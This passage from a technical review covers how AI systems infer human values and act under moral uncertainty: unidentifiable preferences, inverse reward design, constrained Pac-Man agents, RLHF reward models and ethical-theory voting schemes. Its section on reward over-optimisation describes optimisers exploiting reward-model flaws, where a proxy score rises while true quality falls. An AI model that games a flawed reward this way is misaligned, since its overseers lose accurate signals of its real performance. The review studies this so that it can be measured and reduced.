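| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | She always does what she least wants |

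More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the human's policy perfectly. For any reward function and any policy, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a result from work on corrupted reward channels, that whatever the robot does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

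When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates an explanation. Given a program for any sensible account of the owner's wishes and biases, a few extra lines of code can compute her behaviour and construct any row of the table from it. The program for each row is therefore about as short as the shortest one available for any explanation. The sensible account can be reversed just as easily, by pairing the opposite reward function with a planner that seeks the lowest reward, so we cannot even distinguish her values from their negatives by simplicity.

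They also argue that the sensible account is longer than the rows of the table, because it has to record which of her actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. The point about reversed values holds in any language where a minus sign is easy to write.

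The remedy is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a premise about people's values or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. Ramachandran and Amir's learner already includes the assumption that a person takes better actions more often, to a degree set by α. The box example shows how much the robot's conclusion depends on this assumption. The prior probability of a keepsake is 0.2, and the robot sees the owner leave the box where it is for a day. If α is 1, the probability rises to 0.68. If α is 0, her behaviour is random and the probability stays at 0.2. If α is −1, she is perverse and the probability falls to about 0.00001.

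A positive α is a reasonable assumption, but it treats her mistakes as random and independent. Suppose she regards the box as clutter and keeps putting off throwing it out. After three days, the robot with α = 1 is 99% sure the box is a keepsake. Armstrong and Mindermann mention methods that infer preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. These methods help with the biases designers have thought of.

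### Treating a written reward function as evidence

Designers who write the reward function themselves avoid this puzzle but may leave something out. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the written function as an observation about what the designers want. They assume that designers choose a function because it produced good behaviour in the settings they had in mind. If R is the true reward function, the probability that they write R̂ is

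P(R̂ | R) ∝ exp(β × V(R̂, R))

Here V(R̂, R) is the return under R of a robot that optimises R̂ in the development setting, and β represents how carefully the designers chose R̂. Bayes's rule then gives a posterior over R.

Suppose, for illustration, that the designers write a reward of 2 for every item the robot throws out. They may mean exactly that, or they may want −10 for each keepsake, and the prior probability that they care about keepsakes is 0.05. If they developed the robot in a flat that contained only clutter, the written reward is equally likely under both possibilities, so the probability stays at 0.05. If the flat contained one item of clutter and one keepsake, designers who cared about keepsakes would have seen the robot throw one away. If their only alternative was to reward the removal of clutter alone, and β is 1, the probability that they care about keepsakes falls to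 about 0.000003. An omission is therefore evidence of what the designers want only if the matter could have come up during development.

The second stage has to use this posterior. When a robot developed in the flat without keepsakes finds one in a real home, throwing it out has an average reward of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4, so a robot that maximises the average throws it out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of a sample of likely reward functions. The worst case is −10 for throwing the keepsake out and 0 for leaving it, so the robot leaves it. In their simulations, the written reward function covered grass and dirt, and lava appeared only after deployment. The cautious robot avoided the lava far more often than one that optimised the written reward function as given.

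Caution of this kind has two drawbacks. The robot avoids harmless novelties as well as harmful ones because it cannot tell them apart. Its choices also depend on where each reward function places its zero. Adding 20 to every score under the keepsake hypothesis would not change what that hypothesis recommends or how the actions rank by average score. But the worst case for throwing the keepsake out would become 2, while the worst case for leaving it would still be 0, so the cautious robot would throw it out. Designers must therefore choose a common reference point as well as a common scale.

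### Constraints learned from examples in Pac-Man

Other systems infer ethical rewards before they optimise a policy. The best-known example is the Pac-Man agent in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter account of work that Noothigattu and colleagues published in 2018. Pac-Man normally earns 10 points for each dot, 500 for winning and 200 for eating a ghost while ghosts are briefly vulnerable. It loses 500 if a ghost catches it. The researchers wanted the agent to play well without eating ghosts, and to learn that prohibition only from examples.

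They generated the examples with a program instead of people. This program played with an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost and made a random move 3% of the time. From 100 demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning produced weights of 0.00284 for a dot, 0.05507 for winning, −0.97059 for eating a ghost and −0.23434 for losing. As a check, the researchers also ran the method on ordinary play. Rescaling both sets of weights so that a dot is worth 10 makes them easier to compare with the points that produced the behaviour:

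| Event | Ordinary points | Learned from ordinary play | Points behind the demonstrations | Learned from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Winning | 500 | 569 | 500 | 194 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 1,158 | −800 | −3,418 |
| Losing | −500 | −3,890 | −500 | −825 |

The researchers describe the weights learned from ordinary play as almost equivalent to the true ones in terms of the best policy, and the weights learned from the demonstrations also led to the intended behaviour. But both sets are poor estimates of value. Their inaccuracy would matter in a new version of the game where Pac-Man had to eat one ghost to win and would otherwise lose. Under the points behind the demonstrations, winning instead of losing is worth 1,000, which justifies the penalty of 800 for eating a ghost. Under the weights learned from those demonstrations, winning is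 worth 1,019 and the penalty is 3,418, so the agent would choose to lose.

The system trains one policy on the ordinary points and another on the learned weights. Over 100 games, the first averaged 1,676 points, while the second averaged 1,269 and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. An orchestrator chooses which policy controls each move. Its only input is the distance from Pac-Man to the nearest vulnerable ghost. It learns from a blend of the two kinds of reward, and the user sets λ, the weight on the learned constraint.

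The agent ate many ghosts when λ was at most 0.215 and almost none when it was above 0.22. A rough calculation explains the threshold. After the researchers rescaled the learned weights to the size of the ordinary points, eating a ghost was worth about −930 under the constraint and 200 in the game. Counting only these immediate rewards, the blended reward for eating a ghost becomes negative when λ exceeds about 0.18. Effects on later play presumably account for the difference from the observed threshold. At moderate values of λ above the threshold, the orchestrator used the constrained policy whenever a ghost was vulnerable and the ordinary policy otherwise.

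Noothigattu and colleagues kept the two policies separate so that an observer could see which one was in control at each moment. They could instead have merged the two reward functions, or mixed the two sets of demonstrations, and trained a single policy. The separation makes the agent more transparent, but the observer still does not see which value the acting policy serves, because the constrained policy also tries to collect dots and win. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise this mixture of aims, though they consider it a strength that the agent has a goal besides acting morally.

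The designers might have met this objection by holding the ordinary points fixed, since they knew them, and inferring only the additional penalty that explained the demonstrations. Even then, the system would pass on one penalty with no measure of how uncertain it was, and the user would still make the main ethical judgement by setting λ.

### A fixed constraint or a fixed ranking

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) worry in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* that blending ethics into a task's objective can let small adjustments greatly change behaviour, as the narrow threshold in Pac-Man illustrates. They therefore keep ethics as a separate test that a policy either passes or fails, and look for the best policy for the task among those that pass. One version of the test forbids any chance of entering certain states. Another adds up the penalties for neglected duties and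 requires the expected total to stay below a limit.

The resulting loss in task performance is called the price of morality. In Pac-Man, the agent can score at most about 2,170 points if it eats ghosts and 1,370 if it does not, so this price is about 800 points. In a user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer errors and took less time with this method than when they modified the decision model directly. Designers must still choose the test, and a policy that barely fails it counts the same as one that fails badly.

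In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2022), Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues express a moral value as rewards, then build a learning environment in which an agent pursuing its own objective learns to respect that value. Their *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026) extends the approach to several ranked values, each with its own reward function. The agent should do as well as possible on the highest-ranked value, then use the next one to choose among the policies that remain, and so on.

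An ordinary learning algorithm maximises one number, so the designers need a weighted sum that favours the same policy as the ranking. Such weights exist when there are finitely many states and actions. Suppose there are two values, and consider the policies that assign one action to each state. There are finitely many of these, so we can let δ be the smallest amount by which a policy that is not best on the higher value falls short of the best. Let D be the largest difference between policies on the lower value. If the lower value has weight 1 and the higher value has a weight above D/δ, no gain on the lower value can make up for falling short of the best on the higher one. The aligned policy is then optimal for the weighted sum, so an algorithm that finds optimal policies will find it.

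The proof guarantees alignment with the ranking that the designers supply. It also shows that a strict ranking requires the robot to attempt the higher-ranked goal, however small the chance of success. For example, a robot might be able to deliver a parcel directly for 10 points, or stop to rescue a drowning person and deliver it late for 6. Suppose a successful rescue counts as 1, multiplied by a weight. If the rescue is certain to succeed, the weight need only exceed 4 for the robot to stop. If the chance of success is one in a hundred, the weight must exceed 400, and if it is one in a million, the weight must exceed four million.

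Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this design to the Pac-Man agent, but they object to its fixed order of values and to how it treats the agent's own task. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues count the task as an ethical value, called achievement, which never ranks first but may rank above some of the others. When it does, the agent gives up something moral to do its job better, which Knoks and Slavkovik would describe as training it to behave immorally some of the time. Designers can meet this objection by always ranking the task last. The objection to the fixed order is harder to meet, because the guarantee is about following that order.

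The parcel robot comes from a master's thesis by Dargasz (2025), *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, which proposes an alternative to numerical rewards for ethics. Her agent learns rules that connect facts to obligations, such as a rule that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and priorities for cases of conflict. A "moral judge" corrects the rules after particular cases, and the agent then does its job within the obligations they imply. She notes several limitations but reports promising results in a comparison with agents trained in ethical environments like those Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues construct. The design lets the ethical part improve with feedback, and its priorities are easy to inspect. But it doesn't represent how likely the learned rules and priorities are to be right.

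### What a reward model leaves out

The two-stage method in widest use is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses from a language model, and engineers fit a reward model r, usually another neural network, so that

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A response that scores one point higher than another should beat it in about 73% of comparisons. Engineers then train the language model to earn a high score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This second stage ordinarily uses one score for each response, with no indication of how reliable that score is.

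The following example shows what this approach can lose. A user asks an assistant to shorten a contract. There is a 0.6 probability that she wants something brief and a 0.4 probability that she needs every clause.

| Response | Reward if she wants brevity | Reward if she needs every clause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the contract to one page | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Tidy the wording and keep every clause | 0 | 10 | 4 |
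| Add a one-page summary to the full text | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the first stage passes on only the more likely reward function, the assistant cuts the contract, for an average reward of −2. If it passes on the average of the functions, the assistant adds a summary, for an average reward of 6. If it passes on both functions with their probabilities and the assistant can ask at a penalty of 1, asking is best, because the assistant then gets 10 minus the penalty, or 9, in either case.

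Ordinary preference data may not even yield the average, because it records which response each rater preferred but not by how much. Suppose 60% of raters find response X better than Y by 1 point, while X harms the other 40%, who find it worse by 10. If each rater always picks the response that suits them, X wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, which favours Y.

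Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, standard preference learning in effect follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Their alternative gives each response a distribution of scores, so that a wide spread can reveal disagreement between raters. Engineers can then train the language model on a low point of each distribution instead of its centre. In the paper's experiments with a mixture of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, this made a chatbot less vulnerable to prompts designed to extract harmful answers. The method can reveal that raters disagree about X, but if the only data are their choices between X and Y, it cannot show that the minority loses ten times as much as the majority gains.

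### Why more optimisation can make things worse

An error in the reward model matters more the harder the second stage searches. A simple way to search is to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that 99% of responses are ordinary, with true quality spread normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% are really worth −5, but a flaw in the reward model gives them a score above every ordinary response. The true quality of the selected response is then, on average:

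| Responses generated | Chance of selecting a flawed one | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.05 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.79 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.93 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 63% | −2.25 |

As optimisation against a reward model continues, the model's score keeps rising while true quality rises and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judges to supply the true score and training smaller ones on its labels. When they selected the best of n responses, the true score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the selected responses have moved from the original ones. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The constants α and β depend on the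 reward model, so with a better one the decline starts at a larger d.

The usual penalty for moving away from the original behaviour applies equally where the reward model is reliable and where it is unreliable. Engineers can restrain optimisation more selectively by tracking uncertainty. They can train several reward models from different random starting points, then optimise either the lowest score or the mean score minus a penalty for disagreement. If each of five models independently has a 0.1 probability of overrating a flawed response, the probability that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000.

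Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, again using a large reward model to judge the results. In some runs they also corrupted a quarter of the preference labels. When they selected the best of n responses, the cautious rules almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved the final result by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, they always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

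*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. Ensembles worked better when each reward model had gone through its own pretraining, the initial phase of learning from text, than when the models differed only in the last stage of training. Neither kind eliminated the problem, because all the models sometimes made the same mistake. The calculation of one in 100,000 depends on the models making independent errors, which is unlikely when they are trained on the same comparisons. Every member of an ensemble trained on the rankings in Hahm and colleagues' experiment would probably learn to reward the irrelevant keyword, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the reward was correct.

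An ensemble also measures only the uncertainty that comes from limited data. As the number of comparisons grows, all its members will converge on the same difference of 0.41 between responses X and Y, although the raters disagree as much as ever. The distributional method is designed for disagreement among raters, so designers who face both kinds of uncertainty need some way to represent each.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues prove that selecting the highest-scoring response can give worse results as the number of responses grows. They propose a sampling rule that is more cautious where the reward model's score is less reliable, and prove that its performance does not decline with more responses. To decide how cautious to make the rule, designers need some idea of the reward model's error, which the theory measures as an average over the original model's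 responses.

Another approach reduces the uncertainty by collecting new comparisons after each round of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that over-optimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds, though the improvements also became smaller. Some policies that over-optimised early did not recover when later rounds started from them. Restarting from the original model was safer but left less room to improve.

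Cautious scoring would help with the contract. The lowest scores for the three responses are −20, 0 and 6, so the assistant would add a summary. It still would not ask the user what she wanted, although asking was worth 9.

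## Uncertainty across whole ethical theories

The user who wanted her contract shortened could have told the assistant what she needed, but some uncertainty about values can't be settled by asking the user. Two people may agree on every fact about a runaway trolley and still disagree about whether to divert it towards a bystander. A utilitarian holds that the right act is the one that does the most good, while many deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing a bystander, are wrong even when they do more good than harm. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, by Ecoffet and Lehman, brought this kind of disagreement into reinforcement learning. Instead of placing one unknown function in the hidden state, as Abel and colleagues had, Ecoffet and Lehman give the agent several complete theories, each with its own scores and credence, and look for one policy that takes account of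 them all.

### Adding up the scores

In place of a reward function, theory i has a choice-worthiness function Wᵢ(s, a, s′), which scores action a when it leads from state s to state s′. Its credence Cᵢ measures how strongly the agent or its designer believes the theory, and the credences sum to one. The simplest way to combine the theories is to maximise expected choice-worthiness (MEC), which means training the agent on the reward

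R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

This has the same form as Ramachandran and Amir's average reward function, so any ordinary algorithm can optimise it. It also requires the theories to share a scale, which is much harder to justify here. A utilitarian score might count the people harmed, while a deontological score might measure how directly the agent caused the harm, and there is no agreed rate for converting between them.

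Cake or Death shows that MEC's choice can depend on the units each theory uses. (The arithmetic here is not in the paper.) Suppose the agent cannot ask anyone and has a credence of 0.5 in a theory that values cakes and 0.5 in one that values deaths. Under MEC, the agent kills, by 1.5 to 0.5, only because three deaths score 3. If the cake theory gave 10 points for a cake, it would rank the acts as before, but the agent would bake, by 5 to 1.5. To remove the effect of the units, we can subtract each theory's mean score and divide by its standard deviation. For baking and killing, the cake theory's scores change from 1 and 0 to 1 and −1. The death theory's change from 0 and 3 to −1 and 1, so the two acts tie.

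Ecoffet and Lehman ran the same kind of test on a small grid. In their classic trolley problem, a trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander by standing on a switch. The utilitarian scores are −1 for diverting the trolley and −X for doing nothing, and the deontological scores are −1 and 0. With these scores and equal credence in each theory, MEC diverts the trolley when X is above 2. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten leaves that theory's preferences unchanged but raises the threshold to 11, which is more people than were on the track at any point in the experiment. The trained MEC agent behaved very differently after this rescaling.

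Following the philosopher William MacAskill, Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using MEC to merge any theories that share a scale and finding another method for the rest. They acknowledge that a common scale may be difficult rather than impossible to find. Researchers could ask experts for scores directly, or infer the exchange rate between theories from what experts recommend when the theories conflict. MEC would be much easier to defend if either method worked.

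### Giving each theory a budget of votes

For theories without a common scale, Ecoffet and Lehman propose a principle called Proportional Say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of its scores. Every theory has the same voting budget, votes use up that budget at the same rate for every theory, and the agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

Designers could instead multiply each theory's budget by their credence in it, but the result can then depend on how finely they divide the theories. Suppose casting n votes uses n² of a budget, so a budget of b allows √b votes. With credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, utilitarianism wins by 0.77 votes to 0.63. If the designers then split deontology into two versions that agree about the case, with credences of 0.2 each, the two versions get 0.89 votes in total and win. Multiplying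 the votes by the credences, rather than the budgets, avoids this because the two versions' votes add up to what undivided deontology would get.

In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. At every step, the program for theory i casts a vote vᵢ(a) for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total

Σᵢ Cᵢ vᵢ(a)

The total size of the votes, Σₐ |vᵢ(a)|, is then subtracted from that theory's budget. If a program's votes exceed its remaining budget, the agent scales them down to fit, and the program has no votes for the rest of the episode. Each program learns by trial and error to maximise choice-worthiness under its own theory. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where no program could do better by changing only its own votes.

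Nash voting does not depend on the theories' units, but the experiments revealed two flaws. One, Stakes Insensitivity, appeared in the classic trolley problem, where the theory with the higher credence always prevailed, whether diverting the trolley would save one extra person or nine. With only one decision to make, each program used its whole budget of votes on it regardless of the stakes. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the number of people in the second could not be predicted, the programs learned to save some votes if the first was minor, which made the agent somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

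The other flaw is No Compromise. In the double trolley problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit X people. Utilitarianism ranks pushing highest if X is above 1. Deontology ranks doing nothing highest and pushing lowest. Diverting the trolley is a natural compromise when X is large, but apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose it. The program for the theory with the higher credence could always counter its opponent's votes and secure the option its theory ranked highest. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the programs against opponents whose preferences varied, this tactical voting became harder, and the agent sometimes compromised.

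### Votes that must reflect preferences

Variance voting prevents tactical voting by calculating each theory's votes from its scores. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total choice-worthiness that theory i expects if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the compromise policy afterwards. Let μᵢ(s) be the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over the k available actions. The method measures how widely the theory's scores typically vary:

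σᵢ² = E[(1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²]

where E averages over the states the agent encounters. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent between the actions. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies σᵢ by ten, so the votes stay almost the same. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that, under simplifying assumptions, Nash voting would produce the same votes if each program had to represent its theory's preferences faithfully.

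The next table applies the method to one double trolley problem with ten people on the main track, using the paper's scores. The normalised values are a separate calculation.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian, normalised | Deontological, normalised | Total at even credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
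| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Diverting the trolley wins when the credences are equal, and it would win with any credence in utilitarianism between about 0.23 and 0.88. The trained agent also compromised when the credences were fairly close, and it did so more often as X increased.

In the classic trolley problem, variance voting responded to the stakes even when there was only one decision, but it measures those stakes relative to the other cases the agent expects to meet. If X, the number of people saved by diverting the trolley, is always 10, normalising the two utilitarian scores gives 1 and −1, the same as if X were always 2. The agent can tell a serious case from a minor one only because X varied from 1 to 10 in training. For that range, a simplified calculation with even credences puts the threshold for diverting the trolley at about 6 people. If X ranged from 1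 to 100 instead, the threshold would be about 58. Two agents with the same theories and credences could therefore disagree about whether to save ten people if they were trained on different ranges of X.

Variance voting also depends on options that nobody would choose. In another experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday action, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Under variance voting, the agent never took this action but in many cases stopped diverting the trolley, while Nash voting was unaffected. The doomsday action greatly widens the spread of utilitarian scores, so variance voting gives less weight to the difference between one death and X deaths. In a single dilemma with ten people on the track, by the same kind of calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley rises from 0.5 to about 0.77. Removing the doomsday action before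 the vote would solve this example, but designers would have to keep it if even an unlikely theory favoured it.

Some defect of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a deterministic voting system is a dictatorship if it always respects unanimous preferences and its choice between two options never depends on an irrelevant third. Variance voting respects unanimity. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but don't prove, that Nash voting instead ignores irrelevant options. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to choosing a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, but this method is dangerous if the agent uses it repeatedly. If a theory with a credence of 0.001 favours disaster, the chance of disaster over a thousand decisions is about 63%.

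Planning over several steps creates a further difficulty. In one trolley problem, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Lying without then pushing him helps nobody, but agents often did this when each theory's scores came from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that assumes the learner will take its own best action next. The utilitarian scores were therefore calculated as if the push would follow the lie, but the deontological votes then blocked the push. Calculating the scores Qᵢ from the compromise policy largely removed the problem.

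These results illustrate the flaws but measure them less reliably, because Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once and Nash voting often failed to settle. For unstable runs, they showed the stage of training they judged closest to equilibrium. Variance voting was more stable, but they describe a small decision process in which it would alternate between two policies forever.

### What a credence measures

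In all these experiments, the credences are fixed inputs. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that they could come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. They also train the agent with many different credences so that designers can change them later without retraining it. The agent optimises under uncertainty, but it infers nothing about which theory is right. If it could ask a question in Cake or Death, the answer would leave both credences at 0.5 and its behaviour unchanged. It therefore has no incentive to rig its learning about ethics, but it also has no reason to seek advice.

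Their two suggested sources imply different meanings of "credence". It could be a degree of belief that a theory is correct, which should respond to evidence, or the share of people who hold the theory, which describes a disagreement and can be exactly right at 0.5. Suppose 500 people in a survey of 1,000 favour cake, and then one more person says "cake". An agent that believed this person always spoke the truth would raise its credence from 0.5 to 1. An agent that was recording shares would raise it to 501/1,001, or about 0.5005.

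The choice also affects how the agent should combine theories. Proportional Say is easiest to defend as fairness between groups of people, and Ecoffet and Lehman explain it with an imagined electorate. But they define a credence as a degree of belief, and Proportional Say is less compelling as a rule for one person's beliefs. Someone who considers two theories equally likely may reasonably give more attention to the one under which more is at stake, if she can compare the stakes.

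Updating such a belief requires an observation model, as in the ethical POMDP. Observing what happens in trolley cases doesn't help, because the physical outcomes are equally likely under utilitarianism and deontology. People's moral judgements could serve as evidence, but only if designers assume something about how those judgements relate to the truth. For example, suppose a trusted adviser would approve of diverting the trolley with probability 0.9 if utilitarianism were correct and 0.3 if deontology were. If the agent started with equal credence in both theories, her approval would raise its credence in utilitarianism to 0.75. However, nobody has a record of known moral truths from which to estimate these probabilities.

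### Credences that change with the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, treat credences as shares of a population but argue that an agent should adjust them. People usually state their moral views about simplified scenarios, and a theory that suits those scenarios may work badly where a robot operates. Utilitarian calculations are less useful when the robot cannot predict the consequences, and rules are less useful in situations their writers did not foresee. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance.

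Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of insulin in another. With little time or computing power, the robot predicts that the blockade will continue and that the insulin will save more lives. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. The robot's deontological rule, to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, does not depend on this prediction.

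For each action a and theory t, designers supply a factor g(a, t) between 0 and 1 that represents how well the theory works in that context. With one such factor, the adjusted credence is

cₐ(t) = α × g(a, t) × c(t)

where α makes the credences for each action sum to one. Suppose 60% of people favour utilitarianism and 40% deontology, and the factor for the utilitarian judgement of the left room is 0.1. For that room, the credences become 0.13 and 0.87. A more cautious rule, which takes the smaller of g and c before rescaling, gives 0.2 and 0.8. The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

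Szabo and Modgil use the cautious rule and combine the theories by MEC. The left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the right room scores 0 and 3. The right room wins by 1.2 to 0.2. It would also have won without the adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6, because its deontological score is so high. If that score had been 1, the adjustment would have changed the decision. The left room would have won by 0.6 to 0.4 before the adjustment, and the right room by 0.4 to 0.2 after it.

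Szabo and Modgil use two utilitarian theories to show that adjusting credences separately for each action has a surprising consequence. Act utilitarianism judges each act by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism follows established rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they do not. In this version the robot's computing power is even more limited, so every judgement that relies on calculation has a factor of 0.1. Only the two-level theory's judgement of the right room does not rely on calculation, because it follows a rule to save lives wherever possible.

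| Theory | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories score the left room higher, yet the robot goes to the right room. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires an agent to prefer one action to another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same can happen with any method of combining theories if some set of credences can make a high score from one theory beat a low score from another, and if the credences can vary freely with context.

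They argue that this is a form of Simpson's paradox and not necessarily a fault. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, most of the largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university overall admitted men at a higher rate, because women were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the total for the left room depends mostly on the theory that gives low scores to both rooms.

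The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the robot chose well. At Berkeley, the departmental figures were the better guide to whether admissions were unfair to women, which suggests trusting the ranking that all the theories share here. The reversal also depends on each theory's zero point. Adding 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the totals become 4 for the left room and 3 for the right. The choice of zero doesn't affect decisions under ordinary MEC, but it can when credences differ between actions.

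The method also treats doubt about the facts, in this case whether the blockade will last, as doubt about ethics. A design that kept the two kinds of uncertainty separate would leave the robot's credence in utilitarianism at 0.6 and reduce the number of lives the robot expected the insulin to save. A small robot may not be able to make that estimate, so lowering the credence could be a useful shortcut, but it shifts weight to another theory for reasons unrelated to that theory's merits. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences in either of these ways, or that agents should.

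### Weights that follow successful predictions

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) considers two people with different values who share a machine, such as a couple with a household robot. These people, called principals, may also have different beliefs about the world. If their beliefs are the same, the machine should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, according to a result by the economist John Harsanyi. Desai and colleagues show that fixed weights can be wasteful when the principals' beliefs differ. An earlier version of this work appeared in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017).

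Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that must divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's camera and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob thinks the reverse. They could agree to split the cake and get 20 each. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour.

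The general result concerns policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs. Under any such policy, the weight on principal j's utility after a history of observations is proportional to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations | actions)

where wⱼ is the initial weight and Pⱼ is the probability that principal j would have given to those observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, her weight rises to 0.9 and his falls to 0.1. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores only 20.

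Desai and colleagues prove this by constructing a POMDP with a hidden variable that records which principal's view of the world is correct. Each value of the variable corresponds to one principal's beliefs and utility function, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes's rule. This is formally very close to the ethical POMDP of Abel and colleagues, because the agent acts as though it were learning which utility function is right. However, its evidence concerns only the facts, and correctly predicting the colour of a cake is no evidence that Alice deserves to eat it.

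The agent considers red and green equally likely, so its expected weight for each principal equals the present weight, as conservation of expected ethics would require. Based on her own beliefs, however, Alice expects her weight to be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after the robot sees the cake. Bob expects the same for his weight, though at most one of them can be right.

In an experiment on a simulated frozen lake, one principal believed that every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed that moves would fail 20% of the time and wanted it to reach goal 2. When no moves failed, the agent at first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes. (If the weights had started equal, eight successes would have raised the first principal's weight to about 0.86.) When the ice was slippery, the first slip reduced the first principal's weight to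 zero, because they had been certain that no move would fail, and they lost all influence over which goal the agent pursued.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would judge its prospects as the agent acted. This principal, who wanted goal 2, expected to do well until the agent turned, and then the estimate fell sharply. A principal in that position may be tempted to abandon the agreement, so the bet needs to be enforced. If the principals' predictions never differ, the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's rule applies. The weights on rival moral theories that agree about the facts would also stay fixed, so an agent could not use this method to learn which theory was right.

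### Ranking theories and weighing objections

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025), the people responsible for a system rank the moral theories it should consider, rather than assigning credences to them. Theories share a rank if nobody can say which should come first. Each theory can evaluate outcomes in its own terms. A utilitarian theory might use a number, while a rule against stealing might record only whether the agent has stolen.

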